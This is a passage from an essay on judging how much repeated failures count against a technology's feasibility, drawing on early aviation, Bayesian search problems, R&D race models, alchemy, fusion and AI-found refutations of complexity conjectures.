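Langley had a much better engine. His assistant Charles Manly completed it in December 1901, and in later tests it ran for ten hours at a time at 52.4 horsepower. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) gives its weight as 124 pounds, or 207 with its accessories and cooling water. Langley's machine weighed only about 14 pounds per horsepower without the pilot, compared with 62 pounds for the Wrights'.

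The War Department had given $50,000 towards Langley's machine. Langley and Manly copied the layout of unpiloted models that had flown well, and went straight from these to a full-sized powered machine. They relied mainly on a tail mounted on springs for balance, which levelled the machine automatically. Steering "seemed secondary", so they added a rudder in a poor position, behind part of the frame, instead of risking changes to the tail.

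At the launch on 7 October 1903, a pin on one of the front posts caught in the launching car and dragged the machine's nose down. Manly, the pilot, told reporters that the balancing had been wrong, but withdrew this after examining the wreck. He tried again at dusk on 8 December, in gusts of up to 18 miles an hour and with ice on the river, because there was no money to wait until spring. The tail seems to have fallen onto the launching track. The rear wings broke, and the machine reared up to vertical and fell backwards into the water.

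Major Macomb, who watched both trials for the War Department, wrote that the accidents had "prevented any test of the apparatus in free flight". The machine was never in free flight long enough to show whether its controls were good enough, though people often attribute Langley's failure to neglect of control. Manly blamed the launching gear, as he had an obvious interest in doing, and Macomb did call the machine delicate and frail. The trouble lay in either the launch or the structure, and a powerful engine did not prevent it.

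These two failures were therefore weak evidence against flight, and even against Langley's layout. A French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in a machine of essentially the same type in August 1907. But Congress and the newspapers had been so critical that the War Department refused to pay for another trial.

### Did engines decide when people flew?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that engines' power per pound of weight determined the decade in which people first flew, and that insight and experiment determined only who did it first. He used the case in an argument about when AI might match people.

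Kokotajlo guessed that flight had come soon after engines matched the muscles of birds, and then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect figures to check. Their graph shows engines improving over time and the first flight coming at about the time they matched bird muscle. The guess is more credible because Kokotajlo made it before seeing the data. But the data are rough, because Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam engines' weights are for whole locomotives, and the bird figure comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that doubling or halving the bird figure would not change the graph much.

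Chanute's figures and the Wrights' allow a closer check. In *How We Made the First Flight* (1913), Orville Wright says that he and his brother asked engine makers for an 8-horsepower engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. Nobody supplied a suitable one, so they built their own. *1903 Engine*, a historical specification, lists it at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds. A companion specification, *1904-05 Wright Engines*, covers the improved engines that followed. The table lists the engines from most to least weight per horsepower.

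| Engine or muscle | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest steam engines, 1890 | 60 |
| Heaviest engine the Wrights would accept | 25 |
| Bird muscle in ordinary flight, by Chanute's estimate | 20 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 |
| Lightened gas engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| The Wrights' third engine, 1904–05 | 7 to 10 |
| Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 8 |
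| Bird muscle in a brief effort, by Chanute's estimate | 5 to 6 |
| Langley's engine with accessories and water | 4 |

Kokotajlo's reading explains very well why nobody flew before about 1890. At 60 pounds per horsepower, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, leaving 30 of the 750 pounds that the Wrights' machine weighed with its pilot for the wings, frame and pilot. Even inventors who knew everything the Wrights knew could not have flown the machine with such an engine.

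It explains the next ten years less well. Maxim's and Hargrave's engines were already lighter for their power than the one the Wrights flew with, and far lighter than the heaviest they would have accepted. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000. If only the engine had been missing, someone with an excellent engine should have flown before the Wrights, whose engine was mediocre. But steam may have been a poor choice because of the water and fuel it used, in which case the right comparison is with petrol engines, which became light enough only around 1900. The weights are also hard to compare because some leave out the water, as Scientific American's figure for the 1869 steam engine did.

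Gliding is stronger evidence that knowledge was missing, because a glider needs no engine. If engines had been the only obstacle, people could have learned to glide safely centuries earlier. Yet Lilienthal began gliding only in 1891 and was killed gliding, and nobody could reliably control a glider in a strong wind until the Wrights did in 1902.

Kokotajlo could answer that few people had a reason to master gliding while powered flight looked hopeless, and Chanute's career supports this. Introducing Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture, he said that engineers had avoided flight because they could see no motor light enough. He returned to the subject when motors were becoming nearly as light as birds' muscles. Better engines may therefore have brought flight closer partly by persuading able people to work on balance.

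Kokotajlo also argues that a much stronger engine makes the design easier, since a crude and inefficient machine can then fly. This is true of lift but not of balance. The Wrights' engine gave more than the 8 horsepower they had planned for, which let them add 150 pounds to strengthen the machine. Kokotajlo's example of an easy design was a craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor at each tip, but he later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it steady. Inventors before the Wrights had made the same mistake by hanging the weight far below the wings, which made the machine swing like a pendulum.

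Flight probably came after 1890 because engines were not good enough before then. One case cannot show whether it would have come by 1910 without the Wrights, but the rapid improvement of engines and the French flight of 1907 suggest that their absence would have delayed it by years rather than generations. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade may well be right, but an observer in 1895 who looked only at engines would have thought that nothing important was missing.

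### Signs that separate the three explanations

One way to apply Chanute's method to other records of failure is to check whether the failures have different causes that someone can identify and remove. Flying machines failed because engines were too heavy, frames broke, wings lifted too little or gusts overturned them. Overbalanced wheels, which were meant to turn forever, looked just as varied, but they all stopped for the same reason. When every fix loses as much as it gains, a law of nature may be the cause.

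Chanute blamed most of the practical failures on balance, but a shared cause does not prove much by itself. Experimenters also have to make progress against it. Lilienthal's successors needed smaller movements to stay level and flew in stronger winds. Langley wrote that no flying machine had stayed up for even half a minute before his steam-driven model of May 1896, and by the autumn of 1903 the Wrights were gliding for more than a minute with a man on board. The right quantity has to improve, though. Better bearings make a wheel spin longer by reducing its losses, but no wheel ever gave out more work than someone had put in.

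It also helps if parts of the problem stay solved. After Chanute's review, inventors no longer had to wonder whether an engine could be light enough. After 1901, the Wrights could design a wing from their tables and expect it to produce the lift they had calculated. If the same basic question comes back with every new design, the builders probably do not understand that part of the problem yet.

An experimenter can test whether an attempt failed for lack of an input or lack of knowledge by removing the need for the input or supplying more than enough of it. Gliders needed no engine, but people still lost their balance in them. Maxim and Langley had plenty of power and still did not fly. Both results suggested that knowledge was missing. In 1890, by contrast, anyone could calculate that a 60-pound engine was too heavy, and more skill in balancing would not have solved that problem. Wide disagreement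 among experts about basic measurements, such as air pressure, is another sign that knowledge is missing.

None of these signs shows when a technology will arrive. In 1900 Chanute understood why earlier attempts had failed and knew most of the people working on the problem. He thought it "not at all improbable" that someone would fly about a mile with a motor within a year or so. The Wrights' best flight of 1903 came more than three years later and covered 852 feet.

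## Calculating how much the failures should count

Someone who knows why earlier attempts failed still has to decide how far the failures should lower their hopes. The calculation is easiest to follow in a search where each attempt is clearly defined. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a person looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. An assistant puts 80 per cent of letters in the desk and the rest elsewhere. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. The person opens four drawers and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

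### The letter in the desk

Let p be the prior probability that the letter is in the desk, d the number of drawers and n the number already opened. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of finding the first n drawers empty is (d − n)/d. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. Under Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to the evidence, then divides by the total. The probability that the letter is in the desk becomes

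L = [p(d − n)/d] / [p(d − n)/d + 1 − p] = p(d − n) / (d − np).

The unopened drawers share this probability equally, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is

S = L / (d − n) = p / (d − np).

With p = 0.8 and d = 8, the two probabilities move in opposite directions.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk (L) | Letter is in the next drawer (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
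| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

One can get the same answers without algebra by imagining that the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and that the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten. After the searcher has found four drawers empty, six remain. The searcher can open four of those six, so the chance of finding the letter is 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

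Falk and colleagues call L the long-term hope and S the short-term hope. As drawers turn up empty, a searcher can reasonably become less hopeful that the item is in the desk but more hopeful that it is in the next drawer. If the searcher starts out certain that the item is in the desk (p = 1), L stays at 1 however many drawers are empty, so they cannot learn from failure whether it is there.

### How people answered

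Falk and colleagues tried the problem on 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high school seniors in Massachusetts. Each person answered one question about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. One question concerned long-term hope and the other short-term hope. For one, people gave numbers, and for the other they said only whether the probability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

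Thirty-five people gave answers in which long-term hope fell, and 27 gave answers in which short-term hope rose, but only 12 did both. Nobody who had to give numbers got all three right.

The most common mistake, made in 81 of the 122 answers, was to hold one probability constant, either the total or the chance for each drawer (or five minutes of waiting). People who kept the total for the desk at 80 per cent learned nothing from the empty drawers. One compared the search to a lottery, in which past tickets have no effect on the next. Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics lessons were partly to blame, because students learn that a coin has no memory and then apply this to cases where earlier results do matter. People who kept each drawer at 10 per cent lost hope too quickly. They subtracted 10 points for every empty drawer, which leaves 40 per cent after four, when the right answer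 is 67.

The version with two locked drawers helped. A third of a new group of 54 people solved it, but none of them could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. In a survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44 per cent got the long-term question right and 67 per cent the short-term one, and again nobody solved the bus problem. These were students doing a puzzle, and people who search for a living may do better. Still, the results are a reason to write the calculation down instead of judging by feel how discouraging a long record of failure is.

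### Attempts with a fixed chance of success

A person searching a desk can rule out each drawer after opening it. Inventors seldom have a complete list of designs to work through, and a failed trial may not rule out even the design they tried, since a gust or a broken strut can crash a good machine. Falk and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, with an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched. If she picks one of the eight at random each time, every attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success, provided the letter is there. Because her failures don't eliminate any drawers, her short-term hope falls along with her long-term hope. After four failures, her long-term hope is 70 per cent and her short-term hope has fallen from 10 per cent to about 9.

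Now replace the 1 in 8 with h, the success chance per attempt, meaning the probability that a single attempt succeeds if the thing can be done. The chance that n attempts in a row fail is (1 − h)ⁿ if it can be done, and 1 if it cannot. Bayes' rule then gives

P(feasible after n failures) = p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p].

Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the technology is feasible, which start at p to 1 − p, by 1 − h. The table shows the effect of 60 failures.

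| Success chance per attempt (h) | Failures needed to halve the odds | Probability after 60 failures, from a prior of 50% | Probability after 60 failures, from a prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 48% | 89% |
| 1% | 69 | 35% | 83% |
| 5% | 14 | 4% | 29% |
| 10% | 7 | 0.2% | 2% |

The same 60 failures can be almost no evidence or nearly conclusive evidence that a technology is impossible, depending on h, the chance that each attempt would succeed if the technology were possible. People often cite the length of a record of failure, but they would do better to argue about that chance.

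Usually nobody knows h. Suppose someone thinks a technology has an even chance of being feasible and that, if it is, h is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. After 60 failures, the probability that it is feasible is 23 per cent. Using the average h of 3 per cent would give 14 per cent, which is too pessimistic. The failures are much stronger evidence against an h of 5 per cent than against an h of 1 per cent, so someone who still thinks the technology is feasible should now be 92 per cent sure that the lower figure is right. Much of what people learn from a run of failures is that the task is harder than they had hoped. Laplace's rule of succession and Tom Davidson's model of AGI forecasts extend this reasoning to every possible value of h.

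### When knowledge may be missing

The formula has a serious gap because it allows only two possibilities, that every attempt had a real chance or that no attempt will ever succeed. It leaves out machines that are possible but nobody yet knows how to build, as flying machines were before the Wrights.

We can compare three hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one third. The machine may be within reach, with h, the chance that an attempt succeeds, at 5 per cent. Necessary knowledge may be missing, so h is zero for now but may rise later. The machine may be infeasible, so h will always be zero. The chance of 60 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, under the first hypothesis and 1 under the other two.

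| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of 60 failures | Probability after 60 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 33% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knowledge missing | 33% | 1 | 49% |
| Infeasible | 33% | 1 | 49% |

The failures have almost ruled out the possibility that the machine is within reach. Missing knowledge and infeasibility remain equally likely, and another thousand failures would not change that. The probability that anyone can ever build the machine has fallen from 67 per cent to 51 per cent, and no number of failures could take it below 50 per cent. A missing input would affect the calculation in the same way as missing knowledge.

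The philosophers Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, found a similar difficulty in science. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, such as string theory, partly because nobody has found an alternative. Dawid and colleagues prove that this reasoning is legitimate under fairly weak assumptions. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to fail to find one, so their failure makes it more probable that few exist and that the theory is right. But scientists are also more likely to fail if the problem is too hard for them, so their failure supports that explanation too, and may support it more. Anyone who uses the argument has to show that it does not, which depends on judgements about the particular case.

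With machines, too, changing the odds between the last two rows of the table takes evidence that one hypothesis predicts better than the other, such as failures with different causes that builders manage to remove one at a time. If an observer judged such evidence four times as likely under missing knowledge as under infeasibility, even odds would become four to one in favor of missing knowledge. Further failures alone would leave the odds even, no matter how many there were.

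### Why late failures count for more

Knowledge and engines usually improve while people are trying, so h should change from one attempt to the next. In that case (1 − h)ⁿ gives way to a product with a separate factor for each attempt:

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

The failure of an attempt that had no chance of success multiplies the odds by 1, so it doesn't change them. A crash in 1890, when engines were still too heavy, was not evidence about whether people would fly once they had better engines. When h is small, the weight of a failure is roughly proportional to h, so one failure with h at 10 per cent counts for about as much as a hundred with h at 0.1 per cent.

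Let h be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the machine is feasible. Suppose that inventors make 50 attempts with an h of 0.1 per cent, then learn something important and make ten more with an h of 10 per cent, and all 60 fail. If the probability that the machine is feasible starts at 50 per cent, the first 50 failures lower it only to 49 per cent, and the last ten lower it to 25 per cent. Someone who used an h of 5 per cent for all 60 attempts would have ended at 4 per cent.

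The chance that the next attempt succeeds, however, is the probability that the machine is feasible multiplied by the current h. This is 0.05 per cent before anyone has tried and 4.9 per cent after 50 failures and the new discovery. As with the drawers, the next attempt has become more promising despite the failures, but this time the reason is that the inventors have become better at looking, not that they have fewer places left to look.

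An optimist could abuse this by declaring after every failure that the attempt never had a chance. Estimating h before the result is known, and accepting what follows from that estimate, prevents this. Someone who says that the missing piece has arrived and that each new attempt has a 10 per cent chance should halve the odds after seven more failures.

In many economic models of competition in research, a firm that has worked for ten years is no more likely to succeed next year than one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls this property "memorylessness" and builds a model without it, in which a firm's stock of knowledge affects how it behaves during the race.

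### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each attempt has its own, separate chance of success. If twenty inventors take their wing area from the same wrong table of air pressures, all twenty machines will fail to lift, but the failures amount to only one test of the table. Suppose that 60 attempts follow only three designs, each design has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and an attempt succeeds only if its design is sound. If all 60 fail, an even chance that the technology is possible falls to 46 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for 60 separate attempts.

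The search for Air France Flight 447 required a calculation of how much failed searches should count. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, and two years of searching did not find the wreck. The French investigators then asked for a map of where it was likely to be, given all the failed searches. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they made the map. They multiplied the probability of each possible location by the chance that the earlier searches would have missed a wreck there. Aircraft and ships had found no floating debris until the sixth day, and the team thought they should have found some sooner. The team therefore gave a 70 per cent probability to the surface search having been ineffective for most of that time, for unknown reasons, and gave its failure less weight.

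The hardest failure to weigh was that of two ships that had listened for 31 days for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. A ship passing close enough had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon, and each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.92,

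where 0.64 is the chance that both survived and 0.32 the chance that only one did. If the same impact would have spared or destroyed both, the chance was only 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability of missing the wreck was therefore 8 per cent in one case and 28 per cent in the other. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the shared fate and settled on a 77 per cent chance of detection. They also drew a second map on the assumption that neither beacon had worked.

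In April 2011 searchers found the wreck after a week, in a high-probability part of the second map that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. One recovered beacon gave no signal even with a full battery, and both had probably failed in the crash. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had ruled out the area because someone had already searched it.

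The possibility of a shared error also limits how much any number of failures can prove. Let c be the probability that, although the machine is within reach, all the attempts have the same fatal flaw. The chance of n failures, if the machine is within reach, is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − h)ⁿ,

which never falls below c. With h = 5 per cent and c = 10 per cent, 60 failures take an even chance down to 12 per cent, and no number of failures takes it below 9. If c is 50 per cent, the 60 failures leave 34 per cent and count for no more than 13 independent ones. Missing knowledge is a shared flaw of this kind, which is why the three-hypothesis calculation also reached a floor.

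*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a small chance of a hidden fault can matter. Its example is a police line-up. Based on figures from experiments, a witness identifies a guilty suspect only 52 per cent of the time, so ten identifications out of ten suggest that something about the line-up pointed to the suspect. If one line-up in a hundred is biased in this way and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule in the Talmud, under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty had to acquit him.

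Unlike an additional witness, who can make guilt less likely, another failed attempt can never make a machine more likely to be feasible, because an infeasible machine fails every time. Suspecting that the attempts share a flaw therefore weakens the evidence against feasibility but does not reverse it.

### When failures make people stop

All these calculations take the number of attempts as given, although people decide whether to go on partly by looking at the failures. Economists have modelled that decision. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers firms racing to make the same discovery without knowing how hard it is. (The hazard rate is the continuous-time version of h.) When a rival completes an early stage, a firm has less chance of winning but also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic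 R&D Competition with Learning*, firms become more pessimistic when no success comes, spend less on research and may leave the race.

Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, works out exact formulas for a similar race, in which the discovery may not be feasible. His formula for the firms' beliefs is the one above, with e raised to the power −λZ in place of (1 − h)ⁿ, where Z is the total effort of all the firms and λ measures how productive effort is. When there are more firms, their optimism runs out faster, since each learns from the failures of all. His example is cold fusion. After two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature, many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and most failed. Research shrank, but a few people carried on. Effort in Hussain's model can also fall and then level off above zero, because firms pay nothing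 just to stay in the race.

In Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, researchers may give up completely. Each chooses between safe work with a known income s and a risky project. A bad project never pays. A good one pays more on average, g, but nothing at all until the first breakthrough, which comes at random at a rate of λ a year. The working paper of the same title, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), gives the point at which a researcher working alone should quit. It comes when the probability that the project is good has fallen to

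q = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs], with μ = r/λ,

where r is the rate at which the researcher discounts future income.

Suppose that a good project pays five times as much as safe work, and that r and λ are both 5 per cent a year. The researcher should then quit when the probability that the project is good falls to 1/9, or 11 per cent. If the probability starts at one half, it takes about 42 years without a breakthrough to fall that far. But one good project in eight goes that long without a breakthrough, so even a researcher who follows the best policy will sometimes abandon a project that would have worked.

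Ten researchers who shared their results and their rewards would continue until the probability that the project was good fell to about 2 per cent, and would abandon only one good project in 44. If each acts in their own interest, all are tempted to do safe work and wait for somebody else's breakthrough. Cripps and colleagues show that when they all follow the same strategy, they do no more research in total than one person would alone.

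Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher choosing among several projects, only one of which can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, it is worth continuing until the innovation is found, which may never happen. So continued effort is not good evidence of eventual success, nor does giving up prove that more effort would have failed.

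Drug companies seem to learn from failure in roughly the way these models describe, giving most weight to failures whose causes are most likely to affect their own projects. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drugs in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. When a rival's drug for the same disease and with the same technology failed, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project. If the rival used the same technology for another disease, the rate at which they ended projects rose by 18 per cent. A failure with a different technology made no difference on average, even though it removed a competitor. Krieger's checks on projects less likely to have failed on their own suggest that companies were responding to the news, and not just that similar drugs failed at about the same time for the same reason.

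These decisions affect the record that a later observer sees. If 60 yearly attempts fail and everyone gives up for the next 20 years, the observer may mistakenly count 80 failures instead of 60. At an h of 5 per cent, that mistake would lower an even chance to under 2 per cent instead of 4.

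## Comparing other long runs of failure

The formulas for weighing failures require a prior, which has to come from something other than those failures. One way to choose it is to look at other things that people spent a long time trying to build. If 30 out of 100 such projects eventually worked, 30 per cent is a sensible starting point for the next. Forecasters call the group of past cases a reference class.

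### Choosing the cases

Any project belongs to many classes. In 1890 a flying machine was something people had failed to build for centuries, like a perpetual motion machine. It was also a machine for doing what animals already did, and a new use for steam engines, which had done well in ships and trains. Newcomb compared flight with squaring the circle, and the people who argued with him compared it with the century's great inventions. The choice of comparison nearly settles the question, so it shouldn't depend on the answer one expects. The members of a narrower class resemble the project more closely, but there are fewer of them. There may be only a handful of machines that copy something an animal does and took more than a century of attempts, so one more failure would change the estimated chance of success a good deal.

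Selective memory also distorts the class. Flight is a favourite example because it worked, and hardly anyone would now read Newcomb's chapter if it hadn't. Far fewer people mention the nuclear-powered aircraft, which the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build between 1946 and 1961 before giving up.

Suppose 20 of 100 long-attempted technologies worked, and a writer remembers 80 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures. The writer's list will have 16 successes and 8 failures, so the success rate will look like 67 per cent instead of 20. In general, if people remember a success with probability a and a failure with probability b, they will overestimate the odds of success by a factor of a/b, which is 8 here. A list of famous unsolved problems has the opposite bias, because a problem leaves the list when someone solves it.

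Nobody seems to have systematically counted the technologies that people attempted for decades, including those that failed. Davidson had to choose the reference classes for his AGI forecasts by judgement. A proper count would need a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Robert Boyle wrote something like this in the 1660s, a list of twenty-four things he hoped science would achieve, including flying, finding longitude at sea, turning one metal into another, healing wounds at a distance and living like a fish through training alone. Flight and longitude clearly came true. Remote surgery could count as healing at a distance on a generous reading, though Boyle had nothing like it in mind. But one man's wishes are not a representative sample, and few of them were things that many people had tried and failed to build.

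Mathematics offers a rare case in which we know roughly how many problems an AI tried, as well as how many it solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it had to work on. If he was comparing like with like, there were more than 3,700 of them. Someone who read only the manuscripts would not have known about the problems it failed to solve.

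### Gold from mercury

Alchemists tried from late antiquity until the eighteenth century to make gold from cheaper metals. By the 1790s chemists regarded gold and mercury as elements, which no chemical process could break down or convert into each other. This was correct, but many people took it to be true of all processes, not just chemical ones.

An atom's element depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, which is 80 for mercury and 79 for gold. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around the nucleus and involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom. Knocking even one neutron out of a mercury nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts. An atom in a furnace at 1,500 °C has an average kinetic energy of about 0.2 electronvolts, which is tens of millions of times too little. The alchemists' attempts to make gold therefore had no chance of success, and their failures were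 no evidence about whether other methods could work.

Some elements had always been changing into others naturally, but nobody had the instruments to detect it. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, in Montreal, found that the radioactive metal thorium was turning into another element by itself. Soddy later recalled that Rutherford told him not to call it transmutation, or people would take them for alchemists. In 1941 physicists at Harvard bombarded mercury with fast neutrons and made gold, in radioactive forms that decay within days. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near-misses between lead nuclei in their collider had made about 86 billion gold nuclei over four years, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram.

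The alchemists' goal was infeasible only by the methods they tried. It is less clear whether to count it as a success, because physicists can turn mercury into gold, but the alchemists wanted to get rich, and mining is still far cheaper. Two people compiling the same reference class could count this case differently, one as a success and the other as a failure, which is a good reason to define success before looking at any outcomes. The alchemists' record also gave no indication of when the breakthrough would come, because it came from people who were studying radioactivity and were not trying to make gold.

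### Fusion power

Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Researchers have been trying to build a fusion power plant since about 1950. No law of nature forbids fusion, since it happens in the sun and in hydrogen bombs, the first of which was tested in 1952. As with birds and flying machines, the difficulty lies in the differences between the natural example and the machine.

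The sun is an odd model for a power plant because its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, less than a human body does. It is powerful because it is enormous, and its own gravity holds the fuel together for billions of years. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts from about 840 cubic metres of hot gas. That is about 600,000 watts per cubic metre, some two thousand times as much as the sun's core. The gas has to be about ten times as hot as the sun's core, and magnets have to hold it in place instead of gravity.

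Physicists measure progress in fusion by the gain, which is the energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. In 1997 the JET reactor in England reached a gain of 0.67, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, passed 1 in December 2022, when it produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.1.

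That is still a long way from a power plant, because the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot. If a fraction e of the electricity becomes laser light and a turbine turns a fraction t of the fusion energy back into electricity, the plant only breaks even at a gain of

G = 1 / (e × t).

The facility's lasers convert about 0.7 per cent of their electricity into light. If a turbine converted 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity, the fusion would have to release about 360 times the energy of the laser light to break even. Lasers of 10 per cent efficiency would lower that figure to 25, and a plant would need to exceed it to have any electricity to sell. Part of the remaining problem is therefore a missing input, better lasers, which engineers can work on separately from the fusion itself.

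When readers discussed Kokotajlo's argument that engine power decided when people flew, one suggested that fusion might be a counterexample. An optimist in the 1950s could have said that temperature and pressure were the key variables, as power was for flight, and that stronger magnets would solve the remaining problems. Kokotajlo at first thought that the difficulty of controlling the hot gas had held fusion back. A reader who followed the field replied that temperature and pressure probably did matter most, but that a power plant needed far more of them than the sun. Kokotajlo then concluded that fusion was not a counterexample, because the sun was too unlike a power plant to be compared to birds in the case of flight.

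He may be right, but anyone can defend a pattern by finding a difference in each case that doesn't fit it. Saying beforehand which cases count as similar would be more convincing. The same reader suggested a harder case, tiny robots that copy themselves as living cells do. Engineers can already shape matter very finely, but even finer tools might not make up for not knowing how to design such a robot. Kokotajlo said he didn't know enough about the subject to judge. He also accepted that flight was only one example, which should mainly change the minds of people who had given his view almost no chance.

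Fusion has not succeeded after some seventy-five years of work, but its energy gain has been rising, so it would be a mistake to count it as a failure in a reference class. Someone who counted flight as a failure in 1902 would have had to correct that a year later, when the Wright brothers flew.

### Problems that nobody could solve quickly

In computing, a long search without a faster method has often persuaded people that none exists. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, soon found a faster way. To multiply 10a + b by 10c + d, the school method works out four products, ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba worked out only three, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). Subtracting the first two from the third leaves ad + bc, the sum of the school method's other two products,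 which is all the calculation needs from them. Splitting long numbers in half and repeating the trick on the halves reduces the steps to about n^1.585. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million. People had been multiplying for thousands of years, but they had made very few attempts to find a faster method.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had a better record behind it. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem about n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition in a list names three of the variables, or their opposites, and at least one of the three must hold. The problem is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 8 × 10²⁰ for 100 variables.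 This is still exponential, since it equals 2^(0.69n). The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero.

It was false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by AI, whose running time is about

2^(K n log log n / √log n),

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that the proof came with a version that a computer had checked, and that other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. One of its internal models had found the core of it on 16 October, with no human input.

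The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. People who took decades of failure as evidence that no fast method existed were wrong, but the algorithm doesn't refute the view that no practical method was near. Fortnow had distinguished these claims ten years earlier in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He thought nobody could be completely confident that a stronger version of the hypothesis was true, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

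Two more hypotheses had been refuted earlier that month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The best methods took about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second, and most experts thought nobody could lower the exponents. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, called the 3SUM hypothesis central to their field. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of those colleagues, later helped write up its refutation. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. Even for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent below n².

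Vassilevska Williams had come close to this herself. Around 2019 she thought of a way to refute some related conjectures, but it needed the right ingredient from the theory of matrix multiplication. She tried one candidate and it failed. A student, Shyan Akmal, tried a few more, and his notes lay untouched from March 2023. The AI used the same approach with an ingredient that worked. So the decades of failure on 3SUM included very few attempts at the approach that eventually worked, and those few had stopped early.

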